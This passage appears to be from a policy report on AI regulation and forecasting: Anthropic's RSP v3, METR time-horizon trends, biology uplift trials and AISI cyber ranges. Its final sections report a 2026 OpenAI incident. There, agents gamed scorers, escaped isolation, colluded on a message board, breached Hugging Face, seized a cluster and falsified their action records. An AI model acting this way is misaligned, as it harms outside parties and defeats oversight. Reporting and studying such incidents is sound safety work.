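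Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general pledge. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company also says that the political climate is hostile to regulation and that it cannot achieve some safeguards alone. It quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

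The new policy still provides for delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
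| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy does not spell out the last row, but it follows from the others. Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for the change and considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside its formal commitments, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

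In effect, Anthropic replaced part of a trigger rule with a process rule. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it sets itself public, nonbinding safety goals. These measures give outsiders more information, but Anthropic still writes the reports and assesses its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

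The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the new version abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy. Another pointed out that Karnofsky had written the 2024 paper on if-then commitments.

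The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. That paper did call for delay when safeguards were not ready, but it also said that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and it suggested escape clauses for use against rivals who made no such commitments. In his 2026 post, Karnofsky recalls hoping that company practice would become a "floor" for regulation if governments had the will to act, and thinking that company practice might be the best anyone could get if they did not.

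Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but later saw it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. However, they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return. They also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

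In May 2025, Anthropic kept its promise to introduce stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. It withdrew the more demanding promises before its models reached the capability levels that would have triggered them. One company's record is limited evidence, but it suggests that competition can lead a company to abandon a voluntary trigger when the safeguard is expensive. In the two-stage example, a company that abandons its promise under pressure lowers q just as a slow legislature does.

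A law that bound every developer in a country would remove the pressure from domestic rivals, though not from foreign ones. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued earlier that company policies were not enough and that a large risk called for regulation and eventually international coordination. But it also argued that the policies would probably make regulation easier by giving governments existing practices to build on.

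### Burden and the slide towards stricter rules

Industry's two main objections to process rules are that they burden developers and that they lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first by arguing that documentation costs far less than limits on what developers may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on their list, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but a weaker one for a small company with no compliance staff, unless the law exempts developers below a certain size or level of computing power.

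Anthropic's change of policy complicates the reply. A company's willingness to make a promise does not prove that complying with a legal duty would cost little, because the company can revise a voluntary practice that becomes too expensive but cannot revise a law. The change also strengthens the case for a legal duty, because the public cannot rely on a practice that a company may drop.

On the second objection, Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can creep and that this can hurt companies. They answer that reports do not produce stricter rules by themselves, because elected politicians would first have to read the evidence and decide that it justified such rules. They add that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. This answer is persuasive but incomplete. Most of the 15 objectives gather evidence of danger, such as incidents, risk assessments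 and whistleblower complaints, and few would show officials what benefits a restriction might prevent. Officials who mostly receive bad news may overestimate the danger. A legislature could reduce this bias by requiring officials to report on benefits too, and by letting a duty expire if several years of reports reveal nothing serious.

Under a trigger rule, the legislature writes stricter regulations in advance and states what would bring them into force. Developers may prefer this to whatever a frightened legislature would pass after a disaster, because they know what to expect and can prepare for it. They lose that advantage if officials can redefine the trigger at will.

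## How far AI capabilities can be extrapolated

A trigger written into law in advance only helps if legislators have some idea of when models will reach it. Safeguards have to be nearly ready if that is likely within a year, but work on them can wait if it is twenty years away. Forecasts of AI capability are meant to estimate this date, but they predict quite different things. Some extend a measured trend, such as the length of programming tasks that models can complete. Others predict that models will gain an ability they lack, or that AI will change productivity and jobs. A good record at extending trends is little reason to trust a forecast about jobs.

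### How METR builds its trend

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Collect tasks. The first version had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest took a person a second or so, such as picking out a type of file from its name. One of the longer ones was an eight-hour job to make a trading program run faster.
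2. Time skilled people on the same tasks, and take the average (a geometric mean) of the successful attempts.
3. Run each AI model on each task about eight times, and score every run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. Plot the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, and draw a straight line through them.

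The curve in the fourth step gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model's own working time is usually much shorter. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

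A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that horizons double at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. In the line fitted to all the leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

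The good fit does not show how long the growth will last. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off. METR sees no sign of levelling off, but points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the early data can therefore lead to almost any estimate of the ceiling.

### From twelve hours to a working month

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. Horizons had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Over a year, a horizon grows about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days, 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

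Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. The table shows when models would reach a one-month horizon at each rate. The last column uses a stricter standard of 80% success. It assumes that an 80% horizon is a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, which is the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

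| Models used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |

Each of these dates is calculated from one of the rates and holds only if that rate continues. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour starting point reflects the correction, but all three rates predate it.

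Choosing between the rates is hard because a shorter window is more relevant if progress has sped up, but it contains fewer models, so one or two of them can more easily distort the result. Part of the apparent speed-up also came from a change in the tasks. For models released since 2023, the old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new set gave 131, although the models were largely the same. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that it measures something slightly different.

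METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main results are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

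Those figures can be used to check the table. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would by then have reached 24 hours at the 207-day rate, 37 hours at the 131-day rate and 62 hours at the 89-day rate. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the middle result. If the horizon then doubled every 110 days from 40 hours, it would reach a working month in about April 2027. The check is rough because METR had changed the tasks again and a "working week" is a round figure.

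### Where the measurement breaks down

A test can only locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less. The January set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Paying an expert to spend a week on a test problem is expensive, and a reliable average requires several experts.

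In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At the 131-day doubling rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month in July 2026 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, or in November 2027 if it was 5 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

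The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He thinks unreliability is the main weakness of current AI, and that a chart of tasks completed half the time does not address it. He adds that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted METR's warning, could still fail many of the tasks at an 80% standard. This partly helps forecasters, because the same tasks can still measure 80% horizons after they have stopped measuring 50% ones.

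Another problem is that models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get a passing score. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. A legislature that had set a trigger at 100 hours could not have told whether Sol had reached it.

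The human times are also uncertain. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its staff's own peers, and that its results therefore tell us almost nothing about how close AI is to replacing knowledge workers. The data do not support such a sweeping dismissal. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, so this flaw makes models look weaker than they are. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger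 people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and affect the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues said they trusted the slope of the trend more than their estimate of any one model's horizon. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope. If horizons double every 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a projected date by about five months.

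However, equal proportional increases in the human time a task takes may not be equally difficult for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2024. A doubling time estimated from 2023 or 2024 onwards includes some of this easier progress, so it may be somewhat too short for longer tasks. Reported growth up to November 2026 suggests the effect has not been large so far.

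### Test problems and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" (features such as a changing environment) and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved on the messy tasks about as quickly as on the tidy ones.

METR tested AI models on a few real problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the software's maintainers did, because the maintainers already knew the code well. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares a model to a capable new employee on the first day, and a task that counts as 12 hours on its scale might take an experienced insider an hour or two.

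Ramez Naam thinks the gap has become far wider than that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research tasks. He calculates that their agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

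OpenAI presents the same research more favourably. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve is very rough because it rests on only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern suggests that agents became much better at long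 tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% figure is relevant to someone who fears what an agent might manage on a lucky attempt, while the 80% figure is relevant to an employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A hundredfold gap closes in about seven doublings, or roughly two years if each takes 110 days. His case for much later dates therefore depends on the slower growth he sees in OpenAI's data, which so far covers less than a year at one company.

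### How well extended trends have held up

METR was right that time horizons would grow exponentially, but its first trend was too slow. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026. METR's reported figure for Astra was about four times as long, an error of two doublings in 17 months. Kwa and colleagues, who noted at the time that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, had projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At recent rates, they would reach it in 2027.

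A forecaster who knew about the possible acceleration still guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, made when the leading model's horizon was about five hours. The median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the median in February, and by November the longest horizon was about 40 hours. Another forecast looks too high. AI Productivity reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, though she warned that "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down" at that length. To reach 100 hours, a model released in December would have to more than double the November figure.

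*AI 2027* is the most closely examined of the faster forecasts. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario was faster than most of its authors' median forecasts, but it made many specific, checkable predictions.

AI progress soon fell behind the scenario, which had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software, by the summer of 2025. After GPT-5's release, commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on LessWrong, pointed out that the best score was about 75%. They also noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while one of the project's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours in early 2026, a few months late. When the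 AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that most of the descriptive ones were roughly on schedule, but progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected in two years would take about three.

By late 2026, how well the forecast was holding up depended on the measure. Naam reads the scenario as predicting that models would by then complete tasks that take a person months, whereas METR's reported figure was a week. But METR also reported on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research there. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the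 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The comparison with *AI 2027* is loose because a company's index score is not the same as the research speed in the scenario. Anthropic also redacted some of the evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

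If METR is right, the scenario overestimated how long a task AI could complete alone and underestimated how much AI would help researchers before it could work alone for that long. METR found that people still directed the research at Anthropic and mostly used AI as an assistant. A government watching only for models that can do a month's work alone could miss the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development.

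That possibility is also the main threat to the trend method. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. The line should bend upwards if AI does more of the research, and down if money, chips or suitable training problems run short. The historical data cannot show which will happen first. METR's extended trends have been useful over about a year, with errors of a few months in either direction. Nobody has shown that they work over five or ten years, because METR only began publishing them in 2025.

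### Predicting a new kind of ability

A trend in one skill does not show when AI will acquire another. Many of the abilities that worry governments, such as running a long campaign of deception, have not been measured over time, so forecasters rely on judgement.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise does not prove that a low probability was wrong, but the institute found that both groups had underestimated AI across four benchmarks. Despite their better general record, the superforecasters did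 worse than the experts, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

Bengio, who is not sceptical about AI progress, made a similar mistake about abstract reasoning shortly before the first *International AI Safety Report* came out. Other predictions have been too optimistic. For years, developers of self-driving cars promised that the cars were almost ready.

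One AI ability can lag far behind another. METR's November update included work that depends on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for success, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

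A model with a time horizon of a working week may therefore be unable to decide what is worth spending a week on. How much this limits the model is disputed. Models may acquire this judgement within a few years if it improves along with their other capabilities, but it could take much longer if it needs a different training method. One set of results cannot show which is more likely, because a trend can only be seen in repeated measurements. Until METR has given similar tasks to several generations of models, any predicted date will be mostly a guess.

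Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have the same weakness, and are harder to grade because the event has not happened. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved about two decades earlier, from around the middle of the century in 2020 to about 2030 by early 2025, then moved later again during 2025. These changes do not show which date was closer to the truth, but their size suggests caution about any law whose timetable depends on a particular year.

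### Predicting economic effects

Economic forecasts require further assumptions. Even if a model can do a task, a business has to find it cheaper than the alternatives, trust its results and reorganise work around it before using it widely. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who do much besides reading images and remain responsible for the diagnosis.

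Even the effect on a single worker is hard to predict. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists METR consulted expected 39%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. Because tools have improved a great deal since then, the experiment is more useful as evidence of how far people can misjudge their own productivity than as a guide to the effect of AI in late 2026.

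Much of the newer evidence from AI companies comes from asking staff. In METR's November investigation, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. OpenAI found that its researchers would typically give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. These staff clearly value the tools, but the twelvefold gain, if real, had made models improve only about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be due to exaggeration, and some is probably due to the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, which faster programming doesn't shorten.

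An economic forecast can be wrong even when the capability forecast behind it is right, and its errors take longer to detect. METR can measure a new model's time horizon in a week or two, but it may take years to learn whether a profession has shrunk and whether AI was the cause. Few predictions of AI's economic effects have been properly checked against outcomes, so governments have much less reason to rely on such predictions than on a capability trend extended by a year.

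## Whether greater capability turns into harm

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but in at least one case they overestimated how much it would help people in practice. Experts and superforecasters expected 27% of novices with access to AI to complete a demanding sequence of laboratory work, compared with 12% of novices without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the sequence.

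A dangerous capability causes harm only if someone misuses it or the system acts unsafely, and if defences then fail. Researchers know much less about these later steps than about capability. Biology and computer security are the two fields where predictions about these steps have been tested against some evidence.

### What "cannot rule out" means

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" risk in biology. OpenAI uses that label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out this kind of help, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

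These decisions may be sensible precautions, but they are weak evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The tests never clear a dangerous model, but they also fail to clear 80% of harmless ones. Learning that the developer "cannot rule out" danger should raise the government's estimate only to about 24%.

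Anthropic's findings became firmer in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

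Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found this hard to say with full confidence. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic said outright that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities. It still placed that model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a crop-protection exercise. Anthropic's testers paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered plant disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six pairs, the time saved is an estimate, and nobody carried out the plans. In a separate exercise,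 five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift. The new wording requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which Anthropic's models do not. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Whatever the motive, "below CB-2" is now less reassuring than it was. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human trials and arrange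 independent risk assessments.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks from June 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

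Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

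Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

The models' weaknesses and the users' inexperience probably both limited the benefit. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would struggle to notice the mistake. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that people learn by watching.

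The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virus-makers within two months, but it does not refute the wider concern. Developers have since released much more capable models, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also did not test the trained teams that CB-2 is about. Even for novices, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

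The trial does not support the concern either. The pooled estimate is above 1, but the interval around it extends well below 1, so the result is consistent with no effect. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be enough to predict the number of attacks. In another example with invented numbers, 50 people a year try to make a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An uplift of 1.4 raises the expected number of successes from 0.005 to 0.007 a year. Whether that justifies a costly restriction depends on how many people a success would kill and how many people try.

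There is very little public evidence on how many people try to use AI to cause harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). If Anthropic is right, some people with relevant training are at least exploring dangerous work with AI. But this is the company's own account, and research that "could support" a weapon may have a legitimate purpose.

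### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would need to be far larger. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, doubling their odds would raise that to about 12%. A standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 900 participants for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Each participant in the 2025 trial had 156 hours of laboratory time, so a trial of 900 people with the same design would take about 140,000 laboratory hours. A longer trial could use fewer participants if more of them finished.

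Besides being large, the trial would have to use current models and give participants thorough practice with them. It would need separate groups of novices and trained biologists, because the two thresholds concern different people. Participants would have to link the steps into one project and obtain harmless materials for themselves. Officials should also say beforehand how much uplift would change their decision. If they would act on a doubling, for example, the result has to be precise enough to distinguish a doubled success rate from a much smaller effect.

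Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. Hong and colleagues published about six months after finishing their laboratory work, and a trial six times as large would probably take longer. Governments may therefore have to treat each trial as measuring an older model and judge how much has changed since.

Until then, companies set their safeguards largely by judgement, and these hinder some legitimate researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still blocked work with obvious potential for misuse, such as virology. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such large reductions suggest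 that the original filters had stopped a lot of harmless research.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological weapons, because researchers can build an imitation network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built two of these "cyber ranges". One imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

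In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the first range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

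AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also measures the length of shorter security tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The ranges are easier targets than most real networks. They have no staff watching for intruders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results show a dangerous capability but are weak evidence about whether real defences would fail.

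### The breach of Hugging Face

Some of that evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions.

From 8 July, agents used a shared internal system as a message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and over the next few days they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert flagged the agents' activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

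Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated why the agents did this. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

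Many of the agents had been working on problems that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

No person told the agents to attack. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside the task. A few refused to join, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time took part. Agents also developed a way to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests.

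Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main events, but the two are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on their findings.

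### Predictions that came true and predictions that did not

Researchers had warned for years about several of the behaviours in this incident. The table compares common predictions about advanced AI with what happened.

| Prediction | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend | Observed: agents tried to fool a scorer instead of following their instructions |
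| They will break into other people's systems to reach those goals | Observed: agents entered the servers of a real company |
| Separate systems will cooperate without permission | Observed: about 1,200 agents used the message board |
| They will hide their actions from people | Partly observed: agents falsified records, but aimed to deceive an automated scorer |
| They will permanently escape human control | Not observed: OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model |
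| They will cause mass casualties | Not observed |

The agents' unintended goal was also narrow. They were trying to pass a test, whereas forecasts of an AI takeover usually involve a system that seeks power or resources over a long period. Some agents did begin collecting access and passwords for the group's general use, which is closer to what the forecasts describe. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

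The Hugging Face breach shows that a large group of agents can get into at least one real company's network, which the AISI ranges could not show. One breach is not enough to show how often better-protected organisations, such as banks or power companies, would be breached.

### A warning or a containment failure

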